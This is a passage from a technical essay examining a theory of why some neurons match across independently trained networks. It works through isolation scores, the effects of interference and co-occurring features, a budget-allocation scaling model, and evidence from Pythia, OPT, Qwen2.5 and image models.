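The target z, which has variance 1, is the same in both lines because the networks receive the same inputs. Everything else in the first neuron is in ε, which has variance 1/s by the definition of the score, so h/a has variance 1 + 1/s. Likewise, h′/a′ has variance 1 + 1/s′.

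The covariance of the two sums has four parts. The target's covariance with itself is 1. The covariances of z with ε′ and of ε with z are zero, because the target is uncorrelated with the other features and the noise. The last part is the covariance of ε with ε′, and the theory takes this to be zero as well. Dividing the total covariance of 1 by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

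ρ = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

For example, suppose the target supplies 0.6 of the variance in network A's neuron, other features 0.3 and noise 0.1. For network B's neuron, the figures are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The scores are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.69. This equals √(0.6 × 0.8), because the correlation is always the geometric mean of the target's shares of the variance in the two neurons.

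Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. Errors in two measurements make their correlation weaker than the correlation between the quantities being measured. Here the two neurons are imperfect measurements of one feature, and the other features act as the errors. Spearman's reasoning also requires the errors in one measurement to be uncorrelated with the errors in the other.

If two neurons are equally clean, their correlation equals the target's share of the variance in each. If both scores are above 1, the correlation is above 0.5, but a correlation above 0.5 doesn't require both scores to be above 1. For example, if the target supplies 95% of the variance in one neuron and only 30% in the other, they correlate at 0.53. When the correlation is above 0.71, however, the target must supply more than half of the variance in both neurons. The product of the two shares is then above 0.5,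 and since neither share can exceed 1, both must be above 0.5. If the assumptions hold, a sufficiently high correlation therefore requires one dominant feature, which is the strongest support the formula gives the view.

### Why off-target interference is supposed to cancel

The formula depends most on the assumption that ε and ε′ are uncorrelated. Apart from noise, each of them is a weighted sum of the minor features that leak into the neuron. Let bₖ be the weight of feature k in ε, and b′ₖ its weight in ε′. Because different features are uncorrelated, a feature contributes to the covariance only if it leaks into both neurons:

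Cov(ε, ε′) = Σₖ bₖb′ₖ

Dravid and colleagues suppose that L minor features can leak into the neuron, so the weights bₖ and b′ₖ each form a vector in L dimensions. They assume that each network's vector points in a random direction, independent of the other's. The products bₖb′ₖ are then negative as often as positive, and their expected sum is zero. The sum won't be exactly zero for any particular pair of neurons, but its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√L.

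In the example, the leaked features supply 0.3 and 0.15 of the variance. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of weights, the full correlation is

√(0.6 × 0.8) + c √(0.3 × 0.15) ≈ 0.69 + 0.21c

With 100 minor features, c is typically about 0.1 in size, so the correlation changes by about 0.02. With 10,000, it changes by about 0.002. If both networks had the same mixture of minor features, c would be 1 and the correlation would be 0.90.

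The reason to expect independent directions is that a network can pack minor features into its neurons in many ways that work about equally well, as the two four-neuron networks show on a small scale. When there are many features, two networks would rarely arrive at the same mixture by chance. Suppose each neuron responds equally to 10 features drawn at random from 10,000. Two neurons that share one feature then have a correlation of 0.1, and two that share two features have a correlation of 0.2. For a given neuron, the chance that any neuron in a 4,096-neuron layer of the other network shares two of its features is about 15%. In such networks, a neuron without a dominant feature would almost never have a good counterpart.

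With few features, the approximation can be far off. For the four-neuron networks, the formula gives a correlation of 0.33 instead of the actual 0.67, because it leaves out the second feature that the neurons share.

The signs of the loadings also matter, because products cancel only if some are negative. A neuron after a ReLU can't easily have a large negative loading, since a feature that inhibits the neuron often lowers an input that is already negative, and the ReLU outputs zero either way. If all the loadings are positive, every shared feature raises the correlation. Suppose that every minor feature leaks into both neurons, and that its two loadings are the absolute values of independent draws from a normal distribution. The average value of c is then about 0.64, however many features there are, which would raise the correlation in the example from 0.69 to about 0.83. The problem disappears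 if each neuron picks up only a few minor features out of a very large number, as in the 10-in-10,000 case. The theory therefore holds only if the loadings have mixed signs or the sets of features that leak in overlap little.

The noise raises a similar difficulty, because Dravid and colleagues treat it as independent across networks. A trained network ordinarily gives the same activation each time it processes the same input, so most of this "noise" is a response to properties of the input that are missing from the list of features. For example, both networks may respond to position in the text. If the list omits position, their noise terms will be correlated.

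A simulation shows that the argument works when its assumptions hold. Dravid and colleagues built pairs of synthetic networks with between 1,024 and 131,072 neurons and four times as many features as neurons. Both networks in a pair received the same feature values on each of 10,000 inputs. The target loadings matched the scores that the theory predicted, and each network drew its off-target loadings at random. The number of pairs that the mutual rule recovered grew as the theory predicts. This result is useful because the theory concerns correlations, while the mutual rule uses only ranks. The simulation assumes independent mixing, so it doesn't test that assumption. It also gave every feature with a positive score its own neuron, however low the score.

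*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) makes a related assumption, that two systems are likely to mix their features differently, and describes it as something to test. It also gives a partial counterexample from neuroscience: some visual neurons, such as those that respond to faces, have very similar tuning across individuals and even species. This is evidence against the claim that all mixing differs, but it fits the view of Dravid and colleagues, who expect prominent features to have dedicated neurons. Similar mixtures of minor features would be a more serious problem for their view, and a later section covers the evidence for such mixtures.

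### Features that occur together

The formula also treats different features as uncorrelated, though many real features tend to occur together. Suppose there is no noise, and a neuron in network A responds equally to JavaScript and HTML, while one in network B responds equally to JavaScript and CSS, the language for styling web pages. JavaScript has a score of 1 in both neurons, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.5.

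If HTML and CSS correlate at 0.5 with each other but not with JavaScript, the off-target interference no longer cancels, and the correlation between the two neurons rises to 0.75, even though they share no off-target feature. If all three features correlate at 0.5 with one another, it rises to 0.83. Neither neuron has a dominant feature, yet 0.83 is well above the 0.71 that was supposed to guarantee one.

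When features are correlated, their individual contributions to a neuron's variance also no longer sum to the total. Part of the variance comes from JavaScript and HTML occurring together, and the score has no rule for assigning that part to either. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* also assumes uncorrelated features in its theory. It concludes that the qualitative results should hold when real features co-occur, but that the size of the effect remains to be worked out.

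Whether a neuron has one dominant feature also depends on what counts as a feature. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs might count as monosemantic if we are interested in mammals, but polysemantic if we are interested in species. Suppose both networks have a neuron that responds equally to cats and dogs and to nothing else, and the two neurons correlate perfectly. If "cat or dog" is one feature, it dominates both neurons, but if cats and dogs are separate features, neither dominates, and the neurons match because the networks share a mixture. The activations are the same in both cases, so to decide between the two explanations, we need a way to identify features that doesn't depend on the match.

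### The threshold in the theory and the rule in the experiments

The theory counts a feature as detectable if its score is at least τ in both networks, where τ is a fixed number above 1. The experiments use no such threshold, because the mutual rule depends only on rank.

A neuron can therefore have a match without having a dominant feature. In the earlier table of correlations, the rule pairs A3 with B3, which have a correlation of 0.17. If the two neurons are equally clean, then by the formula their common feature accounts for 17% of the variance in each, a score of about 0.2.

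The reverse can happen too. Suppose that JavaScript supplies 55% of the variance in a neuron of network A, and medical text supplies 40%. In network B, JavaScript supplies 55% of the variance in its cleanest neuron, and medical text supplies 95% in another neuron. There is no other overlap. JavaScript has a score of about 1.2 in both networks, but the neuron in A has these correlations:

| Neuron in network B | Shared feature | Correlation with the neuron in A |
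|---|---|---|
| JavaScript neuron | JavaScript | √(0.55 × 0.55) = 0.55 |
| Medical neuron | Medical text | √(0.40 × 0.95) = 0.62 |

The JavaScript neuron in A correlates most with the medical neuron, so the two JavaScript neurons don't match. If rival neurons share only the second feature, the target's score has to exceed about 1.62 in both networks to guarantee that its two neurons are each other's nearest. A score above 1 gives each feature its own neuron within one network, but doesn't guarantee a match in another.

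Dravid and colleagues argue that the mutual rule filters for detectability, because cleaner features produce higher correlations and so are more likely to be matched. They also repeated some of their experiments with looser versions of the rule (k above 1), which they regard as equivalent to lowering a threshold. The equivalence is only approximate, because k sets a cutoff on rank rather than on correlation.

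The direct way to connect theory and experiment would be to require a minimum correlation, but the result would then depend on the minimum. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* gives an idea of how much. It compared one GPT-2 Small model with each of four others after 300,000 training steps, using three different cutoffs for the correlation in excess of the rotation baseline:

| Cutoff | Score at that correlation, if both neurons are equally clean | Neurons above the cutoff |
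|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4% |

The scores in the middle column come from the formula and are somewhat too low because they leave out the baseline, which the raw correlation includes along with the excess. Moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 removes almost four fifths of the neurons. These three values show no sign of a natural gap between neurons with one dominant feature and the rest.

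We could tell which matched neurons have a dominant feature by measuring the scores directly, but in a real network we know neither the features nor their loadings. Dravid and colleagues therefore judge how selective neurons are from indirect evidence, such as the inputs that activate them most.

### Rare features and strong activations

A neuron's strongest activations can come from a different feature than the one that contributes most of its variance. For example, a neuron might add up two independent features, one active on 10% of inputs with strength 1 and the other on 0.1% of inputs with strength 5. The variance of a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength is the square of the strength, times the probability that it is on, times the probability that it is off. The first feature therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the second contributes only 25 × 0.001 × 0.999,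 or about 0.025, even though it causes the strongest activations.

The common feature supplies 78% of the neuron's variance and has a score of 3.6, while the rare one supplies 22% and has a score of 0.28. If another network has a perfectly clean neuron for each feature, this neuron correlates at 0.88 with the common feature's neuron and 0.47 with the rare feature's, so by correlation it is clearly a neuron for the common feature.

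Its activations over a million inputs look quite different:

| Active features | Activation | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 100 |
| Rare only | 5 | 900 |
| Common only | 1 | 99,900 |
| Neither | 0 | 899,100 |

The rare feature is present in all of the thousand strongest activations, but the common feature is present in only a hundred. Anyone who looked only at these activations would notice the rare feature first and might miss the common one.

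Real neurons can behave like this. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 as weighted sums of named concepts, fitted to all of a neuron's activations. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varied with the level.

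They also measured how much a neuron's strongest activations matter to the network by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect on average. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Correlation over all inputs is therefore probably a better guide to a neuron's overall role than its top examples are. The two can give different results, and Dravid and colleagues use both. They match image neurons by correlation and then ask GPT-5.4 whether each neuron's top 20 images share a single visual feature. As they increased the number of images from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 classified fewer neurons as monosemantic, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same.

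A feature with a low isolation score can also be easy to read. In the example, the rare feature has a score of 0.28, but an activation above 3 identifies it without error. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides some evidence of this in GPT-2. In most of the polysemantic neurons it examined, different concepts had different average activations and their ranges overlapped only partly, so the size of an activation helped show which concept was present. In some neurons, the ranges overlapped completely.

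More generally, variance leaves out most of what makes sparse features easy to combine. If two features of equal strength and frequency share a noiseless neuron, each has a score of 1, whether they are active on half of all inputs or on one in a million. But the accuracy of a ReLU readout, as in the earlier two-feature example, depends on how rare they are.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference that the score combines. Alternating interference occurs when the off-target feature is active and the target isn't. A nonlinear readout can often handle this because it only has to distinguish a high activation from a low one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and the readout must then treat two different activations as the same. Toy models tend not to learn mixtures with a lot of simultaneous interference, but they do learn mixtures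 with the alternating kind. Rare, independent features are seldom active together, so a network may gain little by separating them, even if neither dominates their shared neuron.

The neuron's bias can also change the balance. In the example, adding a bias of −1 before a ReLU removes the response when only the common feature is present. The neuron then outputs 4 for the rare feature alone, 5 for both and 0 otherwise, so the rare feature dominates. The linear model describes activations after the ReLU and does not show how the bias and ReLU select among features. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically had large negative biases and were active less often than other neurons. The activation function may therefore help one feature dominate in these neurons.

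A feature's share of the variance depends on the inputs. If the rare feature were active on 1% of inputs instead of 0.1%, it would contribute about 0.25 to the variance. It would then have a score of 2.75, and the same neuron would match a different neuron in the other network. A neuron's top examples also depend on the inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose top sentences in one dataset suggested that it responded to song titles. In a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, its top sentences were unrelated to songs.

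## What that view predicts for larger networks, and what was measured

If a neuron has a good counterpart only when one feature dominates it, then the number of matches between two networks depends on how many features each network isolates well. Larger networks have more neurons, so we would expect more matches, but not necessarily in proportion. Dravid and colleagues model how a network might divide its neurons among features. Their model predicts that as networks grow, the number of matched neurons rises but their share of all neurons falls. They found this pattern in nearly all the language and image models they tested. The agreement is weaker evidence for their model than it looks, because one of the model's main quantities can be set to whatever value fits the data, and some of its other consequences are hard to believe.

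### A budget for isolation

In the model, every feature r has an isolation score sᵣ, the ratio of the feature's variance to the variance from everything else in its cleanest neuron. A higher score makes the feature easier to read, but a network can't raise all the scores at once.

To work out the gain from a higher score s, suppose we estimate a feature from its cleanest neuron. The feature has variance 1, and the interference, after rescaling, has variance 1/s. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate leaves a variance of 1/(1 + s), and our uncertainty about the feature, measured as entropy, falls by ½ log(1 + s). Dravid and colleagues multiply this by the feature's importance w, drop the constant ½, and take w log(1 + s) as the value of isolating the feature. Returns diminish quickly, since raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds less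 than 0.10.

The normal distribution describes sparse features poorly. Under the formula, a score of 1 leaves half of a feature's variance unexplained, but the ReLU readout in the earlier two-feature example left under 3% unexplained when each feature was active 5% of the time. A network may therefore gain much less from isolating sparse features than the formula suggests.

The limit on the scores comes from the total variance. Dravid and colleagues assume that the average variance per neuron stays below some constant V, however many neurons there are, as it should if networks keep their activations at a steady scale. They also assume that every neuron has at least a fixed amount of noise, σ². A feature with loading a in its cleanest neuron then has a score of at most a²/σ², and the squared loadings of all the features add up to at most VN, where N is the number of neurons. The scores therefore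 add up to at most KN, where K = V/σ² is the budget constant. The best scores are those that maximise

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ KN

Dravid and colleagues rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of the rth feature, wᵣ, is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

The solution follows the rule of equal marginal benefit that Scherlis and colleagues applied to capacity. The gain per unit of score is wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), and it must be the same for every feature with a positive score, so 1 + sᵣ must be proportional to wᵣ. The score reaches zero at some cutoff rank r₀, which gives

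sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and sᵣ = 0 beyond it

The features beyond the cutoff don't disappear. The network still represents them, but only as parts of mixtures.

The size of the budget determines r₀. If we treat rank as a continuous variable, the scores from rank 1 to r₀ integrate to

r₀^β/(β − 1) − βr₀/(β − 1) + 1

and this must equal KN. The first term dominates when N is large, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as matchable if its score is at least a threshold τ, which happens up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β). The number of matchable features therefore also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is above 1.

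With β = 2 and K = 1, the integral simplifies to (r₀ − 1)², so r₀ is √N + 1. With a threshold of 3, the matchable features are those up to rank r₀/2:

| Neurons | Cutoff rank r₀ | Matchable features | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | about 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | about 500 | 0.05% |

A hundred times as many neurons give only ten times as many matchable features, so the share falls tenfold. Lowering the threshold to 1 would raise the counts to about 71 and 708 but leave their ratio unchanged.

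### How the number of matches grows

To test the prediction, Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and repeated this at several sizes. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The image models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families and had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers paired each image model with a diffusion model, which generates images. For each combination of families, they fitted the number of matches as a constant times the average number of neurons raised to a power α.

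The fitted exponents were all between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both text and images, and the fits explained around 99% of the variance (R² of around 0.99). The largest language models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches would increase about tenfold over that range, and the share of neurons with matches would fall to about a fifth of its starting value.

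The trend was similar when counting only neurons that three models share, and when using a looser matching rule. The second result fits the model, in which the threshold affects the number of matches but not the exponent. It also partly addresses the concern that a growing number of near duplicates could by itself slow the growth in matches, since the strict rule allows only one match for several similar neurons in one network. In the earlier controls, untrained networks and shuffled inputs produced no comparable growth.

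We can therefore be fairly confident that matches grew more slowly than neurons in these models. Whether they follow a power law is less certain, because each fit used only three to six sizes and a steadily rising quantity can easily reach an R² of 0.99 on logarithmic axes. For example, if the local exponent fell from 0.8 to 0.4 over six evenly spaced sizes, a straight line would still fit with an R² of 0.99, but extrapolating it to much larger networks would greatly overestimate the number of matches.

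DINOv3, a later model family than DINOv2, is an exception. Dravid and colleagues matched its models with the same kind of diffusion models and found no clear trend in the number of matches as model size increased. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that pushes its intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and they suggest that this changes how neurons organise features. That is plausible but untested. If it is right, the growth in matches depends on the training method, which the allocation model leaves out, as well as on the features in the data.

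The tests also covered only base models, and the largest pair was OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. The trend might not continue in larger models or hold after the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### What the exponent says about β

In the model, the exponent α equals 1/β, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply that β is between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently. Any α between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so the model could also have accommodated an exponent of 0.3 or 0.9. The measurements test only the prediction that α is below 1, which follows from the assumption that β is above 1.

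An independent estimate of β would make the test much stronger. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) gives two estimates of a related quantity. It treats what a network learns as discrete pieces, or quanta, and assumes that how often each is needed falls as a power of its rank. The rate at which loss falls with parameter count implies an exponent of 1.083. Clusters based on a model's gradients gave about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

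If we used these as values of β, the number of matches would grow with exponents of about 0.92 and 0.81, clearly faster than Dravid and colleagues found. The prediction falls to 0.69, just inside the measured range, only at the upper end of the second estimate, around 1.44. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that token frequencies fall with an exponent close to 1, which would also make the matches grow faster than measured, almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

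These comparisons don't refute the model, because a feature's importance depends on more than its frequency. Dravid and colleagues define importance as the feature's value for reducing the loss, which also depends on how predictive and how relevant to the task the feature is. Still, the available estimates give little support for a β between 1.4 and 2. It is also a little surprising that the exponents for text and images cover the same range. Under the model, this would reflect similar importance distributions in the two kinds of data, but it might instead reflect something common to the networks or the matching procedure.

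The earlier simulation with synthetic networks doesn't settle the question either. Dravid and colleagues ran it with values of β from 1.5 to 3, and the number of recovered matches grew with an exponent close to 1/β each time. The exponent stayed within about 0.05 of 1/β when they varied the budget constant, the number of features and the number of inputs. But they built the theory's scores into the networks, so the simulation can't show that training would produce those scores. Also, only features with a positive score have their own neurons, and the number of these features already grows as N^(1/β), so matching any fixed share of those neurons would have produced the right exponent too.

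### One neuron with most of the variance

The continuous approximation is good for counting features but poor for the few most important ones. If we keep the ranks as whole numbers, feature r's share of the budget in a very large network is r^(−β)/ζ(β), where

ζ(β) = 1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + …

At β = 2 this sum is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the top feature takes 1/1.64, or 61%, of the budget. The top ten together take 94%. With 10,000 neurons, the top feature has a score of about 6,170. The number of matchable features is then 39 instead of 50, and with a million neurons it is 390, so it still grows tenfold. These figures follow from the model's equations, but Dravid and colleagues do not report them.

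Every neuron contains noise of at least σ², so to reach a score that high, the top feature must contribute at least 6,170σ² of variance to its cleanest neuron. With K = 1, the features can contribute at most 10,000σ² to all 10,000 neurons combined. One neuron therefore has more than 60% of the total, and its activations vary almost 80 times as widely as those of an average neuron. The result is less extreme when β is smaller. At β = 0.7, the top feature's share of the total is about 34%. One could easily look for such a neuron in a trained network by ranking the neurons by variance.

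The concentration arises because the scores have no upper limit. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature's capacity can't exceed 1, so any remaining capacity is available to other features. Here, the most important feature keeps receiving budget long after it is clean for practical purposes. At a score of 99, it already supplies 99% of its neuron's variance.

Suppose the maximum score is 99, and again β = 2, K = 1 and the threshold is 3. The budget that the top features no longer use then goes to less important ones. The cutoff rank becomes N/18, and the number of matchable features becomes N/36. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 280 matchable features and one with a million has about 28,000, so the share is 2.8% at any size. The share is also constant for any other fixed maximum and any value of β. The prediction that the matched share falls therefore depends on top features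 becoming purer without limit as networks grow, which seems unlikely to happen in training. In real networks, the number of matches may well grow more slowly than the number of neurons, but probably for some other reason.

Dravid and colleagues derive the budget using the fact that a score can't exceed a²/σ². A feature reaches that maximum only if its cleanest neuron contains no interference from other features, and the scores add up to KN only if no feature has any loading outside its cleanest neuron. A network that mixes features therefore has a budget smaller than KN. The model's assumption that this smaller budget is still proportional to N doesn't follow from the limit on variance.

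### The growing gap in selectivity

The model also predicts that larger networks should isolate any given feature more cleanly. In the example, the tenth feature's score rises from about 100 in a network with 10,000 neurons to about 10,000 in one with a million. Meanwhile, more features lack a clean neuron, and the neurons they share are less clean on average. Dravid and colleagues call this growing gap the Neuron Polarization Effect. Since they couldn't observe the scores directly, they looked for the effect with other measures of selectivity.

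For language models, the researchers measured how each neuron affects the prediction of the next token. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. They computed the cosine between this vector and the vector the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. If the neuron favours a few tokens, most of these cosines are close to zero and a few are large, so their distribution has high kurtosis. They subtracted 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, to get the excess kurtosis.

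For example, if the cosines for 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, the excess kurtosis is zero. If just 50 of those tokens have a cosine of 0.3 instead, the excess kurtosis rises to about 33.

In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of the matched neurons rose with model size, while that of the unmatched neurons fell and stayed near zero. The gap also grew with size in OPT and Qwen2.5. But kurtosis concerns a neuron's output, while the isolation score concerns the features that drive its activity. A neuron that responded only to JavaScript would still have low kurtosis if it slightly raised the probability of thousands of tokens.

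For image models, Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify whether each neuron was monosemantic, based on its top 20 images. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. In OpenCLIP, the share classified as monosemantic rose with size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models gave similar results.

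They checked the judge with a prediction task. They first showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for a neuron in OpenCLIP, along with maps of where the neuron was active. It then had to pick out the images that activate the neuron from ten new ones, five of them the next strongest and five from the weaker half. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Of the images it picked, 87% activated the neuron, but it missed about 30% of the images that did.

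This shows that GPT-5.4 can recognise what a neuron's top images share with similar images, but it doesn't directly test whether its verdicts of monosemantic or polysemantic are right. If a neuron's strongest activations come from lipstick and wild boars, a good judge could predict its next five images and still be wrong about whether the two belong to one feature. A bias that is the same at every network size would do little harm to the comparison, which depends on the trend across sizes.

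Selection could explain part of the gap. If the matching rule tends to pick the most selective neurons, and the matched share falls with size, then the matched neurons in a large network are a more exclusive group. Suppose selectivity had the same normal distribution in every network, and the rule picked the top 5% in a small network and the top 1% in a large one. The average of the matched neurons would rise from 2.1 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. But the average of the unmatched neurons would also rise slightly, because that group would include more of the selective neurons. Dravid and colleagues found that the unmatched average fell, so selection alone can't account for the result.

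The allocation model doesn't fully account for it either. In the example with β = 2, the average score of the matchable features rises from about 200 with 10,000 neurons to about 2,000 with a million. Almost all of the increase comes from the few top-ranked features. The median matchable feature is around rank 25 in the small network and rank 250 in the large one, and its score is about 15 in both. Each feature becomes cleaner as the network grows, but more features keep crossing the matching threshold with low scores, so the share of matchable features above any fixed score stays the same.

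If GPT-5.4 labels a neuron monosemantic when its isolation exceeds some fixed level, the model predicts a constant share of monosemantic neurons among the matched ones, but the measured share rose. The rise in average kurtosis is closer to the model's prediction, because a few extreme neurons can raise an average. The image results support the broader idea that matched neurons are more selective, and more so in larger networks, but they don't follow from this division of the budget.

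### Code, mathematics and JavaScript

If larger networks isolate more features, the additional matched neurons should respond to less important features, which may include those of specialised kinds of text. To test this, Dravid and colleagues took a held-out part of the Pile and found the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron. They sorted the passages into five kinds of text and divided each kind's share of the passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so if it made up 24% of the passages, its ratio would be 2.

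In Pythia, the ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data and number of tokens, so the shift doesn't come from larger models training on more code. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no such shift. The pattern in Qwen2.5 was similar.

The shift fits the prediction, but rarity alone can't explain it. Conversation makes up about 4% of the tokens and mathematics about 3%, yet their ratios moved in opposite directions. All the mathematics comes from DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated problems in a few standard formats. Neurons that respond to such regular text may be easier to match for reasons other than importance.

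One experiment shows more concretely how selective a matched neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript in the Pile. Among the matched ones, they chose the neuron with the highest average normalised activation on its top 20 passages. They used the same rule to choose an unmatched neuron from the same layer. They used each neuron to filter CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages in which JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest until they had about 16 million tokens, the size of the whole JavaScript portion.

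They scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. These shares are nearly equal because every selection is as large as the JavaScript portion. Finally, they continued training GPT2-1.5B on each selection and measured its perplexity on unseen JavaScript. A perplexity of 3 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

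| Training data | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron's selection | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron's selection | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron recovered nearly all the JavaScript, and the functions it selected were as useful for training as those selected using the true labels, within the margin of error. The unmatched neuron's F1 was barely better than chance, but training on its selection still closed about 60% of the perplexity gap between random functions and those selected using the true labels. Many of the functions it selected were in PHP and similar web languages, which apparently helped the model learn JavaScript too.

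The experiment shows that a matched neuron can be an excellent detector. Because it compares only one matched neuron with one unmatched neuron, it can't show how much matching improves the odds of finding such a detector. A stronger test would compare many matched and unmatched neurons with the same label. The experiment also provides little evidence about the isolation score. The ranking uses averages over whole functions, which have about 280 tokens each in the JavaScript portion, and much of the off-target interference may cancel in the averaging. A neuron could therefore separate the languages almost perfectly even if JavaScript accounted for only a modest part of its token-to-token variance.

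### Whether larger networks stay in superposition

The allocation model assumes that a network of any size represents more features than it has neurons, so that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' work on how superposition affects the loss of larger models.

Liu and colleagues used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training rule that either shrank the features' directions towards zero or pushed them towards length 1. Under weak superposition, only the most frequent features had directions, and most of the loss came from the features without them. If frequency fell as rank to the power −1.2, the loss fell roughly as the width to the power −0.2, so doubling the width reduced it by only 13%. Under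 strong superposition, all the features had directions, and the loss came from their overlaps. The average squared overlap is about 1/m in m dimensions, so doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

They then examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as the width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 predicted for strong superposition.

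This is good evidence that language models keep overlapping directions for many more tokens than they have dimensions. It is only indirect evidence about neurons, because the language-model head reads from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, whereas the matched neurons are in the feed-forward blocks. Tokens are also unusual features because the model must score every one of them. There are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap unless the model ignores most of them. Liu and colleagues note that the transformer layers also contribute to the loss, and that they didn't study why language models end up in strong superposition.

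A fixed vocabulary also doesn't show that the number of features keeps up with the size of the network. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50 per dimension at a width of 1,000 but only about six at a width of 8,000. In toy models with a fixed number of features, Guo and colleagues found that the number of represented features per dimension rose with width at first, peaked around the width at which every feature had a direction, and then fell. To stay as crowded as a small network, a large one has to represent more features. Natural data may well contain enough of them, but the toy models can't establish that.

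But the predicted number of matches hardly depends on this assumption. The derivation requires only that the number of features exceed the cutoff rank r₀, which is far smaller than N. In the example with 10,000 neurons, about 100 features have a positive score, and 50 of them are matchable. Both numbers would be the same whether the network represented 200 features or 200,000. We therefore can't infer from the measured exponents whether these networks represent more features than they have neurons.

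## The view that networks can share features without sharing neurons

If two networks mix the same features in different ways, few of their neurons will match, so the number of matched neurons doesn't measure how many features they share. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) therefore argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that researchers should separate the features before comparing networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* extends the argument to measures that compare whole layers instead of single neurons.

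Dravid and colleagues also assume that networks mix their minor features differently, so they agree with Longon and colleagues about why most neurons lack counterparts. But they want to know which neurons recur across networks, while Longon and colleagues want to know which features do.

### One feature against a mixture

In the simplest case, a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and a neuron in the other carries n features equally:

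h = z₁
h′ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/√n

The features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so both neurons also have variance 1. Only z₁ appears in both, so their correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for n = 3 and 0.32 for n = 10. The formula of Dravid and colleagues gives the same result, because z₁ accounts for all of the variance in one neuron and 1/n in the other. If both neurons carry n features and share only one, the correlation falls to 1/n.

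Longon and colleagues also consider two networks that group the same features into different pairs. The first network groups them as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the second as (2,3), (4,5) and so on. With six features and a last pair of (6,1), the neurons have these correlations:

| | Features 2, 3 | Features 4, 5 | Features 6, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Features 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
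| Features 5, 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best one-to-one pairing has an average correlation of 0.5. None of these neurons would count as universal under Gurnee and colleagues' rule, which requires a correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline.

However, this example doesn't quite show that the networks share six features. If a neuron adds features 1 and 2 equally, and no other neuron carries either, we can't tell the two features apart. Each network then represents three sums, which differ between the networks, so the low correlations are correct. The argument works only if we can recover the individual features from the mixtures.

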